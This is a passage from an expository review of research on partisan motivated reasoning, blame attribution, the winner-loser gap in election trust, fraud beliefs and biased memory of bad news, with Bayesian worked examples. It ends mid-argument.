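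Bisgaard's *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* (2019) reports four experiments in Denmark and the United States, with 3,258 participants in all. Participants read either good or bad news about economic growth. Supporters and opponents of the government changed their opinion of the economy in the same way, but they credited their own party for good news and blamed others for bad news. They did so even when they answered in their own words and the question did not mention the president or the government. Because Bisgaard assigned the news at random, neither shifting party loyalties nor politicians' speeches can explain the difference.

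### How large is the shift in blame?

In *Is the Government to Blame?*, Tilley and Hobolt (2011) compared selective evaluation with selective attribution. They ran four experiments in Britain in January 2009, during a severe recession under Labour, each with 1,500 to 2,000 people. In two, they told participants whether experts held the government responsible for the economy or for healthcare, then asked whether things had improved.

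These experiments found little selective evaluation. When experts attributed the state of the economy to global changes, opposition supporters rated the past year 0.1 points lower on a five-point scale than Labour supporters did. When experts attributed it to the government, the gap was 0.3 points. For healthcare, the experts' opinion did not significantly change the gap. But even participants who heard nothing from experts gave the economy close to the lowest possible score, which left little room for supporters of different parties to disagree about it.

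In the other two experiments, participants read good or bad news and then rated how responsible the government was, from 0 to 10. In the economic news, they read that Britain was doing either considerably better or considerably worse than most other countries. The table gives the average ratings, some of them calculated from the published estimates.

| | No news | Bad news | Good news |
|---|---|---|---|
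| Economy, Labour supporters | 6.65 | 6.38 | 6.40 |
| Economy, opposition supporters | 8.20 | 8.53 | 7.75 |
| Healthcare, Labour supporters | 8.26 | 7.41 | 8.12 |
| Healthcare, opposition supporters | 7.78 | 8.54 | 6.80 |

On healthcare, both groups assigned responsibility in the way that suited their side. Labour supporters held the government 0.7 points less responsible after bad news than after good news, while opposition supporters held it 1.7 points more responsible.

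On the economy, Labour supporters held the government almost equally responsible after either kind of news, so the shift came from the government's opponents. The opponents' response may have been fair, because if Britain is doing worse than other countries in the same world crisis, the crisis alone can't explain its results, and the government is a more likely cause. By that reasoning, Labour supporters should also have held the government more responsible after the bad news.

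People interested in politics shifted responsibility much more than people who were not. The interested people may care more about their party, but they probably also have firmer opinions about which party governs well, so this difference doesn't show that wishful thinking caused the shift.

### Party labels and job titles

People can shift blame more easily when several officials could deserve it. In *Attributing Blame*, Malhotra and Kuo (2008) asked Americans to rank seven officials by how much they were to blame for the deaths and damage in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Some participants saw the officials' parties, some saw their job titles, and some saw both. Party labels led people to blame officials of the other party, while job titles led them to more principled judgments.

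Party labels affected blame in only five of 14 cases in the study, which had 397 participants, according to Bullock's *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"* (2011). The effect was even weaker when participants also saw the officials' jobs. In *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* (Malhotra, 2008), Democrats and Republicans who learned the job titles shifted blame in the same direction.

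In *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution*, Healy, Kuo and Malhotra (2015) studied how people assigned blame for the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. They chose officials whom presidents of both parties had appointed, so they could truthfully link each official to either party. Partisan bias was strongest for officials whose jobs had some bearing on the attacks.

This can be true alongside the finding that job titles weaken the bias, although the two seem to conflict. A job title gives people of both parties the same reason to blame one official more than another. But if an official's job had nothing to do with the attacks, hardly anyone will blame that official, so there is little blame for a party label to increase. Heider's second condition, that people accept a welcome explanation only if it is plausible, leads to the same prediction. Similarly, *Are Governors Responsible for the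 State Economy?* (Brown 2010) argues that party loyalty affects how people divide responsibility between a governor and the president only for matters that the two actually share.

None of these experiments shows that partisans' wishes caused the bias, because a party label is also information. Someone who believes that one party usually appoints weaker officials has a reason to suspect an official from that party, whether or not she wants to blame him.

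### How two fair-minded people can blame different causes

Suppose a supporter and a critic of the government see the same bad growth figure. Before seeing it, both thought the government and outside forces were equally likely to be the main cause of the figure. Both also believe that when the government is the main cause, a competent government produces a good figure 80% of the time and an incompetent one 20% of the time. When outside forces are the main cause, good and bad figures are equally likely. The two people disagree only about how likely the government is to be competent, which the supporter puts at 90% and the critic at 10%.

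The supporter would expect a bad figure 26% of the time if the government was the main cause (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%), and 50% of the time if outside forces were. By Bayes' rule, she should put the chance that the government caused the bad figure at 26/76, or 34%. The critic would expect a bad figure from this government 74% of the time, so he should put that chance at 74/124, or 60%.

| | Supporter | Critic |
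|---|---|---|
| Government caused the figure, if it is bad | 34% | 60% |
| Government caused the figure, if it is good | 60% | 34% |
| Government is competent, before the figure | 90% | 10% |
| Government is competent, after a bad figure | 83% | 6% |

The supporter credits the government for good figures and excuses it for bad ones, and the critic does the reverse. Bisgaard found this same pattern, but neither person in the example cares who is in power. Their wishes may have shaped their first opinions of the government, but don't affect how they interpret the figures.

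The supporter can fairly blame outside forces, but she must also become less sure that the government is competent. She and the critic should both multiply their odds that it is competent by 7/13. After five bad figures in a row, she should be only 29% sure that it is competent, and should think it slightly more likely than not that the government caused the latest one. An experiment in which people read one piece of news and say only who was responsible can't distinguish her from someone protecting a party. To do so, it would also have to measure how competent people think the government is before and after the news.

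The political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that supporters of different parties change their beliefs in the same direction over time but continue to disagree, as unbiased people with different prior beliefs would. Bisgaard replies that partisans may accept the facts and then cancel the facts' political effect by shifting the blame. But a difference in blame does not prove bias either, because the supporter and the critic in the example blame different causes while both learn what they should about the government.

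Bisgaard has some evidence that prior beliefs are not the whole explanation. In his American experiment, 1,310 people rated arguments about whether President Obama was responsible for the economy. One argument was that he was responsible because a president can easily raise or cut government spending. Democrats thought this a much better argument when the economic news was good than when it was bad, and Republicans thought the opposite. A president's power over spending doesn't depend on last year's growth, so people who judged only the reason should have rated the argument the same either way. However, people may rate an argument partly by how believable its conclusion is, and the supporter in the example has good grounds to find "the government caused this" more believable after a good figure. The ratings are therefore evidence, but not proof, that people's wishes affected their judgment.

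### Different trust in the same source

Partisans can also reach different conclusions because they trust different sources. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, work out how a Bayesian should treat a source that may be biased. For example, a newspaper biased against the government would blame it for a slump whether or not the government had caused it, while an impartial and well-informed newspaper would do so only if the government had caused it.

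Two readers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the government was to blame. One thinks there is a 20% chance that the newspaper is biased against the government, and the other thinks there is an 80% chance. After reading a report that blames the government, the first should be 83% sure that the government was to blame and the second only 56%. If the newspaper had cleared the government instead, both should have believed it completely, because a newspaper biased against the government would never have cleared it.

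Young and de‐Wit tested the model by asking participants what a fictional character should conclude from a source's claims about a government policy. The model predicted their answers well. The policy belonged to an invented country, so participants had no party of their own to defend. The result shows that people can allow sensibly for a source's bias, but the study did not test whether they do so when their own side is at fault.

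Lyons and Jaeger (2014), in *When politicians and governments fail, people blame the other party*, found that people blamed the party they opposed for government failures even when experts said otherwise. This stubbornness is hard to interpret, because participants may have ignored the experts either because they disliked the answer or because they already thought such experts were biased.

People sometimes accept bad news from sources they trust. In May 2010 Denmark's centre-right government, which had played down the budget deficit, began to treat it as a serious problem and proposed spending cuts. Bisgaard and Rune Slothuus used a survey that questioned the same people before and after this change. The government's supporters came to see the deficit as a bigger problem, and the gap between them and opposition supporters disappeared. If they had only wanted to defend the government's record,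 they should have resisted this view. Trust in their leaders explains the change more easily, though they may also have wanted to believe that the cuts were necessary.

### Separating what people want from what they expect

People usually expect good things from the party they support, so their wishes are hard to tell apart from their expectations. *The Heart Trumps the Head* (Tappin, van der Leer and McKay, 2017) separated the two by asking people, before the 2016 American presidential election, which candidate they wanted to win and which they thought would win. Of the 811 people in the analysis, 405 expected their preferred candidate to lose. Most of these wanted Donald Trump to win but expected Hillary Clinton to.

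Each participant then read about polls suggesting that either Trump or Clinton would win, and again rated who was likely to win on a scale from 0 to 100. For a Trump supporter who expected Clinton to win, polls favoring Trump were welcome but contradicted his expectation, while polls favoring Clinton were unwelcome but confirmed it.

Participants moved further toward polls that favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not they had expected that candidate to win. They also moved further toward polls that contradicted their expectations than toward polls that matched them, probably because many had started out almost certain and could hardly become more so. Among 370 people who were less certain at the start, the median shift was 3.1 points toward welcome polls and 0.7 points toward unwelcome ones, and whether the polls matched their expectations made almost no difference.

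So expectations about the winner can't explain the bias, but trust in pollsters might explain part of it. A Trump supporter who thinks that pollsters favour Clinton has good reason to give more weight to a poll that puts Trump ahead. This would explain the bias among Clinton's supporters only if they thought that pollsters favoured Trump, which seems less likely. Yet they showed a similar bias once Tappin and colleagues left out people who had started out almost certain. Wanting their candidate to win therefore probably caused some of the bias, at least in people's judgments about who would win.

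Su (2022), in *Updating politicized beliefs*, also found signs of motivated reasoning in an experiment with 1,222 people. Participants changed their estimates less on political questions than on neutral ones, and those with different ideologies disagreed more after seeing ambiguous information. But the smaller changes on political questions may also have occurred because participants were surer of those answers to begin with, and people who are surer should change their minds less.

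Thaler's experiments with truthful and lying sources deal with this problem better. Participants put more trust in messages that favoured their own party, and neither firm opinions nor distrust of a particular newspaper could justify the difference. This is good evidence that political wishes affect what people believe. But the experiments don't test how people assign blame, because participants judged only whether a message was true, and someone may accept every fact about a bad result and still shift the blame for it.

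## Why do losers say the contest was unfair?

Calling a contest unfair appeals to losers because they can accept the loss and still believe their side deserved to win. But winners complain too, and in the best-known study of a disputed contest they complained more.

### Two views of one football game

On November 23, 1951, Princeton beat Dartmouth in a rough game of American football. Princeton's star player left the field with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player broke his leg. The two colleges' newspapers then argued about who had played dirty. For *They Saw a Game*, Hastorf and Cantril (1954) questioned 324 students a week after the game. Of the Princeton students, 86% thought Dartmouth had started the rough play. Of the Dartmouth students, 36% thought so, and most blamed both teams.

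Hastorf and Cantril then showed a film of the game to 48 Dartmouth and 49 Princeton students and asked them to mark every foul they saw. The table gives the average counts.

| | Fouls by Dartmouth | Fouls by Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The two groups of students agreed about Princeton's fouls and disagreed only about Dartmouth's. The losing side, Dartmouth, therefore did not accuse Princeton of fouls that Princeton's own students missed. Either Dartmouth's students overlooked some of their own team's fouls, or Princeton's students saw too many, or both. The study has no correct count to compare with the students' counts, but the referees penalized Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, which suggests that Dartmouth did foul more.

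Hastorf and Cantril concluded that no single game existed "out there" for people to observe. That goes too far, since both groups watched the same film and a neutral referee could have counted the fouls. The study also can't show that wishes caused the disagreement. The Princeton students watched the film about a month after the Dartmouth students did, and by then their college's publications had accused Dartmouth of deliberate violence. Someone who expects dirty play will look harder for it. One Dartmouth alumnus who had heard about the fouls couldn't find them in the film, so he decided that someone had cut them out and telegraphed to ask for the missing part.

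### A card game with known rules

Researchers have to choose the losers at random to find out whether losing itself makes people call a contest unfair. Molina, Bucca and Macy (2019), in *It's not just how the game is played*, did this with a two-player card game. Each player gets nine cards, and the first to discard them all wins the round. A player has to beat the card the opponent just played, or pass, so high cards are valuable. Before the next round, the players exchange one or two cards.

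The researchers randomly assigned about 1,000 people to different versions of the exchange. In one, the players swapped randomly chosen cards. In another, the winner of the last round traded their best cards for the loser's worst, which helped the loser catch up. In a third, the loser traded their best cards for the winner's worst, which helped the winner stay ahead. Whoever won more of the seven rounds got a $5 bonus on top of the $2.50 that everyone received. Players then said whether the outcome was fair and whether luck, skill or the rules had mattered most.

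The game involved almost no skill, according to the researchers' own summary in TheScienceBreaker, *It's not just how the game is played*, but winners were more likely than losers to credit talent instead of luck. ZME Science (2019) reported that about 60% of winners called the game fair, compared with 30% of losers. The difference was largest when the players swapped random cards. When the rules helped the winner stay ahead, the share of winners who called the game fair fell more steeply than the share of losers who did. But winners were still more likely than losers to call it fair, even when the rules favoured them most.

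The card game gives clearer evidence than surveys can. If poor people call the economy unfair more often than rich people do, they may be making excuses, or they may really have had worse opportunities. In the card game, both players knew the same rules, and luck decided who benefited from them. Winners and losers should therefore have had the same ability and past experience of unfair treatment on average, so the difference in their answers must come from winning or losing.

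Random assignment doesn't show why the result had this effect. Players who thought they were good at cards may have taken a win as a sign of skill, as players may have done in the mole game. This explains answers about skill better than answers about fairness, because players already knew how the exchange worked. It is more likely that winners called an uneven game fair because they wanted to deserve the money, although some may have meant only that nobody broke the rules.

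Kandul and Nikolaychuk (2023), in *I win it's fair, you win it's not*, similarly found that people's views of whether a procedure was legitimate depended on whether it had favoured them. The procedure chose which player in a game would decide how to divide a sum of money. It seemed to depend on what participants did but was random.

### Surprised losers and surprised winners

After an election, supporters of the losing side usually trust the vote count less than supporters of the winning side, a difference political scientists call the winner–loser gap. In *Suspicious Minds*, Mongrain (2023) asked whether the gap depends on what people had expected. Mongrain used a long-running survey of American voters, which in 2020 included questions about the fairness of the count both before and after the election. Mongrain classed people as surprised if they had predicted the wrong winner or said they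 didn't know who would win.

In 2020, trust in the vote count fell about 0.52 points more, on a four-point scale, among losers who were surprised by the result than among losers who had expected it. The corresponding gap was 0.34 points among independents and 0.28 among winners. Surprised Biden supporters had no defeat to excuse, so surprise, or something that goes with it, must reduce trust even without a motive to excuse a loss. If it had the same effect on losers as on winners, it would account for a little over half of the losers' 0.52 points. The rest could come from motive or from what losers already believed about fraud.

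The survey questions differed slightly before and after the election. Respondents first said how accurately they thought votes would be counted in November, and afterwards how often they thought votes are counted fairly in the country's elections. People surprised by the result may also differ from others in ways that affect their trust, although the pattern held after Mongrain adjusted for political knowledge, cynicism and belief in conspiracies.

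Surprise had much less effect in most other elections. In 2012, surprised losers trusted the count only 0.13 points less than other losers, and surprised winners 0.15 points less than other winners. In 2016, fewer than 5% of Democrats and only 25% of Republicans had predicted Donald Trump's victory, but Mongrain found no clear effect of surprise.

An unexpected defeat can make people less satisfied with democracy without making them think the vote was unfair. Mongrain describes research on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, which found that people who wanted to remain and had expected to win were less satisfied with democracy afterwards than those who had expected to lose. But their expectations made no significant difference to how fair they thought the referendum had been.

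### Fraud as an inference from losing

Surprise might make people suspicious only if they already think fraud is plausible and have an idea of who would commit it. Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager (2023) tested this idea in *A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election*. They surveyed 1,642 Americans on November 4, 2020, the day after the election, while officials in six key states were still counting votes.

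Participants said which candidate they wanted to win and how strongly, who they thought would win an honest vote, and how likely fraud was to affect the result. Each then saw one of two maps, chosen at random, showing either Biden or Trump winning, and answered the questions about fraud again. Supporters of both candidates became more suspicious of fraud when the map showed their candidate losing and less suspicious when it showed him winning. The changes were larger in people who cared more about who won.

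Dartmouth's *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems* (2023) found that about a third of participants attributed a hypothetical loss almost entirely to fraud. A model that didn't include motivated reasoning predicted participants' answers well. It applied Bayes' rule to three beliefs: how likely fraud was, who would win the honest vote, and which side would benefit from fraud. It fitted the answers better than models in which people believe what they want, and better than models that didn't include all three beliefs.

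A simplified version shows what each belief contributes. Suppose that fraud, if it happens, always decides the election for the side that commits it. Let F be the chance of such fraud, O the chance that it would help the opponents, and V the chance that the voter's own candidate wins the honest vote. Then

chance of fraud after a loss = F × O / (F × O + (1 − F) × (1 − V))

The top line of the table describes a voter who thinks there is a 20% chance of fraud, is 90% sure that her candidate will win the honest vote, and is 90% sure that any fraud would help the other side. Each of the next three lines changes one of these beliefs, and the last line changes two.

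| Beliefs before the result | Chance of fraud after a loss | Chance of fraud after a win |
|---|---|---|
| F = 20%, V = 90%, O = 90% | 69% | 3% |
| Fraud less likely (F = 2%) | 16% | under 1% |
| Honest vote could go either way (V = 50%) | 31% | 5% |
| Fraud could help either side (O = 50%) | 56% | 12% |
| Both could go either way (V = 50%, O = 50%) | 20% | 20% |

In this example, a voter's suspicion depends most on whether she thinks fraud is plausible and whether she expects her side to win the honest vote. If she has no opinion about who is more popular or who would cheat, she learns nothing about fraud from the result, however likely she thought it was.

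Without assuming any wishful thinking, the same calculation can reproduce the pattern in *Suspicious Minds*, where surprise reduces trust among both winners and losers, but more among losers. If the voter had been only 10% sure of winning the honest vote, she would put the chance of fraud at 20% whether her candidate won or lost. A surprised voter is therefore 49 points more suspicious than an unsurprised one after a loss, and 17 points more suspicious after a win. If voters initially put the chance of fraud at 2%, the difference after a loss shrinks to about 14 points, which may be why surprise mattered less in elections with fewer accusations of fraud.

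Wishes may still have played a part, despite this model's success. The model starts from what people already believed about their candidate's popularity and their opponents' honesty. Mongrain notes that people's election forecasts lean heavily toward the side they support, so wishes could have shaped those starting beliefs. Participants were also responding to an imaginary result, and a real defeat might give them a stronger wish for an excuse. The study does show that a sudden rise in suspicion after a loss is poor evidence of motivated reasoning at that moment.

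*Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* (Brody, 2022) explains resistance to evidence by extreme prior beliefs alone. In one example, a single noisy observation makes an undecided person 99.7% sure of the truth. It would reduce the confidence of someone who was 99% sure of the opposite to 24%, but someone who saw only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong would still be 99.97% sure of the false belief.

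Extreme priors can explain why a few people never change their minds about whether an election was stolen, but not why suspicion in the survey rose or fell with the map, because people that certain would hardly have responded to it. Several moderately strong beliefs that support one another fit these changes better.

### Did confidence change sides with the winner?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, two years after Trump had won back the presidency. States United Democracy Center's *Survey* (2026) polled the same 1,222 Americans just before and just after the midterms. The share of Democrats confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%, while the share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%. After the 2024 election, confidence had risen among Republicans instead.

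Voters on the winning side were more confident in both elections, but trust among the losers was still high in 2026. *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) found that 81% of people who voted for Republican candidates were confident that their own vote had been counted accurately, as were nearly all of those who voted for Democrats. Republicans still held the presidency, which may have made the defeat easier to accept.

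Some of the Democrats' recovery in trust was probably a fair inference. AP's *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026) reported that 55% of Democratic voters in October 2026 were confident that votes would be counted accurately, down from 75% in 2022. One Democrat told AP that he feared Republicans would intimidate voters or seize ballots. Trump had been trying to extend federal power over elections, so the fear had some basis. When the vote went ahead and their party won, Democrats with this fear had good reason to trust the process more, just as the debater should trust the panel more after a win.

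But Republicans saw the same vote. *After months of anxiety over Trump administration's tactics, voting runs smoothly* (Huseman, 2026) reported small glitches but few major problems on election day. If people judged elections only by how well officials ran them, such a smooth vote should have reassured both parties, or at least not made Republicans more doubtful. *Confidence in elections among U.S. local officials* (Plutzer, Adler and colleagues, 2025) notes that trust generally responds more to who won than to how well officials did their job.

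People also distrust distant counts more than nearby ones. *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026) reports that 94% of voters thought the 2026 midterms were run well in their own community, compared with 83% for the country as a whole. The two sides differed sharply over whether mail ballots had been counted accurately nationwide. Voters can see their own polling station and may know the people who work there, but they rely on others for news of voting elsewhere. That leaves more room for suspicion, whether or not they want to believe the election was unfair.

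### Do losers mean what they say?

A voter who tells a pollster that the election was rigged may believe it, or may only be expressing loyalty or anger. Pennycook and Rand surveyed voters three days after the media declared Biden the winner in 2020 (*Examining false beliefs about voter fraud*, 2021). Most of the Trump voters in their sample said that fraud was widespread and that Trump had won. Those who knew more about politics and followed the election more closely were more likely to say so. This pattern fits either explanation, because the keenest supporters have the most reason to express loyalty and have also heard the most claims of fraud.

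Other evidence suggests that at least some people sincerely believe the claims. Calvillo, Rutchick and Garcia (2021), in *Individual Differences in Belief in Fake News about Election Fraud*, mention a former police captain who pulled a gun on a man he wrongly thought was organising a fraud scheme. They also asked 376 people to judge nine false headlines about the election. Approval of Trump was the strongest predictor of belief in the headlines (standardized coefficient 0.52), but a general readiness to believe in conspiracies also predicted it (0.27). The questions measuring that readiness named no specific conspiracy theory, so insincere answers given to support a party are unlikely to explain that part of the result.

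Many Americans already suspected election fraud before Trump's defeat. *The 2020 presidential election and beliefs about fraud* (Enders et al., 2021) found that these beliefs were common and stable in surveys from 2012 to 2020, and only occasionally related to party. After the election, though, belief that the other side had cheated rose among Trump voters and fell among Biden voters, according to PsyPost's description of a study that surveyed people five times.

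Leaders' claims may explain some of that difference. Mongrain points out that Trump told his supporters both that he would win in a landslide and that Democrats would try to steal the election. A supporter who trusted him would then hold all three beliefs that made the voter in the example so suspicious after a loss. That supporter could conclude by ordinary reasoning that there was fraud, whether or not Trump believed his own claims. We therefore can't infer much about Trump's motives from surveys of his supporters, or about their motives from his speeches.

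Such claims do not always persuade people. Before the 2026 midterms, the Trump administration again told Americans not to trust the results, but a poll suggested that most Republicans were not convinced (Note, 2026, *Trump's attempts to challenge midterm election integrity are failing*). Democracy Docket, the site that published the article, opposes those attempts, so it may have chosen a poll that suited its case.

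### When the losers are right

Some losers have a good case. In the card game, losers who had to hand over their best cards were right that the rules favoured their opponents, so what needs explaining is why any winners called that version fair. In the 2000 presidential election, Al Gore lost to George W. Bush despite winning more votes, so Democrats who complained about this had their facts right. Whether the rule is unfair is a question of values, but we can check whether people apply their values consistently by asking if they would object to the same rule when it helped their own side.

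Losing is only weak evidence of cheating. Checks whose results don't depend on who won provide better evidence. Plutzer and colleagues explain that nearly every American voting system has safeguards to track ballots and equipment, and that more and more counties use paper ballots, which officials can count by hand to confirm the electronic totals. They cite the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which listed 181 proven cases of voter fraud from 2020 to 2023. That is about 45 a year across more than 3,000 local jurisdictions. Some fraud may go undetected, so the true number could be higher, but fraud large enough to decide a national election would be much harder to hide than a single false ballot.

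A check has to test the specific accusation. A hand count can show that a machine reported the wrong total, but finding ineligible voters requires examining the voter records. Suppose the surprised loser in the example accuses officials of altering the totals, and a hand count would detect such tampering 95% of the time. If the count finds nothing wrong, her suspicion should fall from 69% to 10%. If it finds a large discrepancy that honest mistakes can't explain, she was right to complain, even if she wanted an excuse for losing.

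## What makes the bias last, and what corrects it?

A hand count can permanently correct a losing voter's suspicion only if she keeps remembering the result. Bad news about oneself can also fail to have a lasting effect on beliefs, since people seem to remember it less well than good news.

### Bad news fades

In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2019) gave students in Bonn ten puzzles like those in intelligence tests. He grouped each student with nine earlier participants and asked the student how likely they were to rank in the top half. He then told the student whether they had ranked above or below each of three randomly chosen group members. Beating at least two of the three counted as good news, so students with the same rank could get good or bad news by chance.

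Some students estimated their chances again on the same day, and others a month later. Just after the news, Zimmermann told one group that they would have to judge their rank in a month and would be paid for accuracy. The table shows the average change in students' estimates, in percentage points.

| Second estimate | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | +10.8 | −14.2 |
| One month later | +11.1 | −3.8 |
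| One month later, with warning | +12.8 | −15.8 |

Without a warning, good news kept its full effect, while bad news lost almost three-quarters of its effect. Students who received no news gave almost the same average estimate a month later, so confidence did not simply rise with time.

Zimmermann offered other students €2 if they could recall, a month later, how many of the three people they had beaten. Of the students who got good news, 91% remembered correctly, compared with 50% of those who got bad news, who tended to remember their result as better than it was. All but one of these students had known the answer about twenty minutes after hearing it.

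A quarter of the students with bad news answered "I don't recall", compared with 4% of those with good news. This answer earned nothing, while a guess might have won €2. The students probably did not misunderstand the payment, because only one in 45 people answered "I don't recall" when Zimmermann gave them a difficult memory test about numbers. He thinks the students still had the memory but were avoiding it. When he raised the reward to €50, the share of students with bad news who remembered it correctly rose from 50% to 77%. Guessing can explain only part of that increase, because the share would have risen to only about 56% if everyone who had said "I don't recall" had picked one of the four possible answers at random.

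A student who knew about this pattern could partly correct for it. If good and bad news were equally common, a student who couldn't recall the news should be about 87% sure it was bad.

Zimmermann measured beliefs and memories in different students, so he can't show that the students who forgot were the ones whose confidence recovered. He also ran the sessions with the warning and the €50 reward more than a year after the others, so those students may have differed in other ways.

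*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) found a similar pattern in people with good reason to remember their results. The study followed 239 managers of food and drink stores, who competed every quarter for bonuses. The median bonus was about 22% of base pay. Each quarter, managers received the complete ranking and discussed their results with a superior. The researchers asked them to recall where they had placed in a ranking they saw about two months earlier. They also offered managers about $22 for correctly predicting which fifth of the next ranking they would be in.

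The researchers compared managers' predictions with a statistical forecast based on each manager's past results. Of the managers, 48% predicted a better result than the forecast did, and 21% predicted a worse one. This comparison covers only 77 managers with long records, but the pattern was similar with a forecast that needed fewer past results. More experienced managers were no more accurate. Those with less than two years in the job predicted correctly 36% of the time, compared with 35% for those with more.

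The best-ranked managers remembered their rank accurately, while the others made large, mostly flattering errors. If carelessness were the only cause, the best-ranked managers would have remembered doing worse than they did. Managers with flattering memories were also more likely to make overconfident predictions. Their memories may have made them overconfident, but a confident manager who has forgotten her rank may also guess that it was good. The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky?* describes three studies of about 900 investors, who also remembered their investments as better than they were.

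The overconfident managers hired fewer assistant managers and, in an experiment, gave employees less discretion. They performed as well as the other managers, whereas the manager in Heidhues and colleagues' model, who also tightened control, got steadily worse results.

### Expecting to learn the truth

People may treat bad news more fairly when they are about to find out whether it is right. Drobner's (2020) *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution* suggests that people can't enjoy a flattering belief if the truth will come out almost at once. He put 200 people in groups of four and ranked the members of each group by their scores on an intelligence quiz. He told half the people that they would learn their rank by the end of the session, and the other half that they never would. Everyone then estimated their rank again after hearing whether they had beaten one other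 member of their group.

Drobner compared how far people changed their estimates of their rank with how far Bayes' rule says they should have. For each extra place that Bayes' rule required, people who would never learn their rank moved 0.67 of a place after good news and 0.08 after bad news. People who would learn it moved 0.53 of a place after good news and 0.65 after bad news.

People who did not expect to learn the truth did respond to bad news, despite how these figures look, but they took little account of how strong it was. Drobner estimates that when Bayes' rule implied a drop of half a place, people in both groups lowered their estimates by about 0.36 of a place. When it implied a drop of a full place, those who expected to learn the truth lowered theirs by 0.68 and those who did not by 0.39. The final estimates of those who did not expect the truth were on average only 0.05 of a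 place too optimistic, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses to bad news was only marginally significant, with 50 people in each group.

Among people who would never learn their rank, those who got good news also rated the quiz as more important for success in study and work than those who got bad news did. Drobner found no clear difference of this kind among people who would learn their rank.

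Psychologists find asymmetric updating more consistently than economists do, and expected disclosure might explain why. Psychologists usually ask about future illnesses, while economists ask about a test that the experimenter has already marked. But the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. Drobner did not test what happens when the truth will come out in a few months or years, as it often does in a career. Zimmermann's warning worked over a month, but students were told to expect a paid question about their rank, not to expect the answer.

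Disclosure is least likely to help with excuses that nobody will ever check. The debater may never find out whether her panel was biased, even if she later learns how good her method is.

### Choosing softer feedback

Castagnetti and Schmacker found that people choose feedback they can easily discount. They give the example of a student choosing between two supervisors who both praise good work. One criticises bad work, while the other says nothing about it. The second supervisor's silence is also bad news, but the student can overlook it more easily than criticism.

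Their experiment recreated this choice with coloured signs. In one format, bad news came as a red sign reading "You are in the bottom half". In another, it came as a gray sign with three dots. The gray format was less informative, so choosing it lowered participants' expected earnings. Even so, 36% preferred it when the news was about their intelligence test, compared with 17% when it was about a random number.

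Participants also chose between two equally informative formats, one with gray signs for bad news and the other with gray signs for good news. 74% chose to soften the bad news when the news was about the test, compared with 47% when it was about a random number.

The researchers randomly assigned another 229 people to a format to see how the format itself affected beliefs. The table shows the weight these people gave to each kind of news, where 1 is correct.

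| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence test, red sign for bad news | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Intelligence test, gray sign for bad news | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Random number, gray sign for bad news | 0.76 | 0.94 |

Plain wording therefore seems to make people take bad news about themselves more seriously, though it may not remove the asymmetry completely. Only 55 people received explicit news about the test, and the researchers calculated that with a group of that size they could easily miss a gap of less than about 0.42 between the two weights. Drobner and Goerg found a smaller gap than that, 0.32, among students who had read that their test mattered.

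### How much bad news is enough?

Voters seem to stop defending a favourite candidate once they have learned enough against him. *The Affective Tipping Point* (Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson, 2010) analysed the behaviour of 189 people in a mock primary election in Iowa with invented candidates. Participants had 25 minutes to read about four candidates from their own party, and named a favourite after about seven minutes. The software then began to give that candidate positions they disagreed with, at a rate of 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 80%, depending on the group. For example, a participant who supported abortion rights might learn that her favourite opposed them.

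Redlawsk and colleagues fitted a curve to the change in participants' ratings of their favourite candidate. The curve peaked when about 13% of what participants read about him was unwelcome. He ended up rated lower than a candidate with no unwelcome information only when that share passed about 28%. The researchers think voters first defend a favourite by recalling his strengths, until growing anxiety makes them reconsider. In line with this, participants took about 10% longer to read unwelcome items, and those who saw a little unwelcome information later remembered the most good things about their favourite. In the group that saw the most unwelcome information, fewer than one in five voted for their original favourite.

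The fall in ratings is well supported, but the rise before it is not. The three groups that saw the least unwelcome information did not differ significantly from one another, and only 18 people saw none. Ratings could also rise without motivated reasoning, because a voter who learns that her favourite is wrong on one issue in five also learns that he is right on the other four, and she may have expected worse.

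Participants had also known their favourites for only a few minutes, so people may keep defending a party much longer if they have supported it for thirty years. Participants were not asked to divide blame, either. A voter who stops defending a mayor's record could still blame the city council for it.

### When more results do not help

Redlawsk and colleagues mention the statistical argument that enough data eventually outweighs what people believed beforehand. The argument fails for someone who started out certain, and it assumes that people weigh the data fairly.

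Suppose a man wrongly believes that he is in the top half of his group, and receives signals that are each right with probability q. He gives good news a weight of G and bad news a weight of B, and otherwise keeps his earlier belief. In the long run, his confidence falls only if

G / B < q / (1 − q)

The right-hand side is the number of bad signals he can expect for every good one. It is 2 for signals that are right two-thirds of the time, as in the earlier example, but only about 1.2 for signals that are right 55% of the time. If he gives good news 1.7 times the weight of bad news, as Drobner and Goerg's students did when the test mattered, the 55% signals will make him more and more certain that he is in the top half. Getting more of them will only speed this up, so he needs signals that are right more often to correct his belief.

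If he also forgets news at the rates in Zimmermann's recall experiment, remembering 91% of the good and 50% of the bad, the ratio rises from 1.7 to about 3. Signals that are right two-thirds of the time could correct him if he had only one of these biases, but not if he has both.

People may also learn little from more results when they can't separate two possible causes. After five straight losses before the same panel, another loss would leave the unbiased debater's confidence in her method at 39%, and a win would raise it only to 41%. If she instead debated before a new panel, with the usual 20% chance of being unfair, a loss would lower her confidence to 28% and a win would raise it to 53%.

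Changing panels also lets the evidence outweigh a stronger wish for her method to be good. The table shows how much each loss changes the odds that the method is good, and how strong the wish would have to be at every loss to cancel that change.

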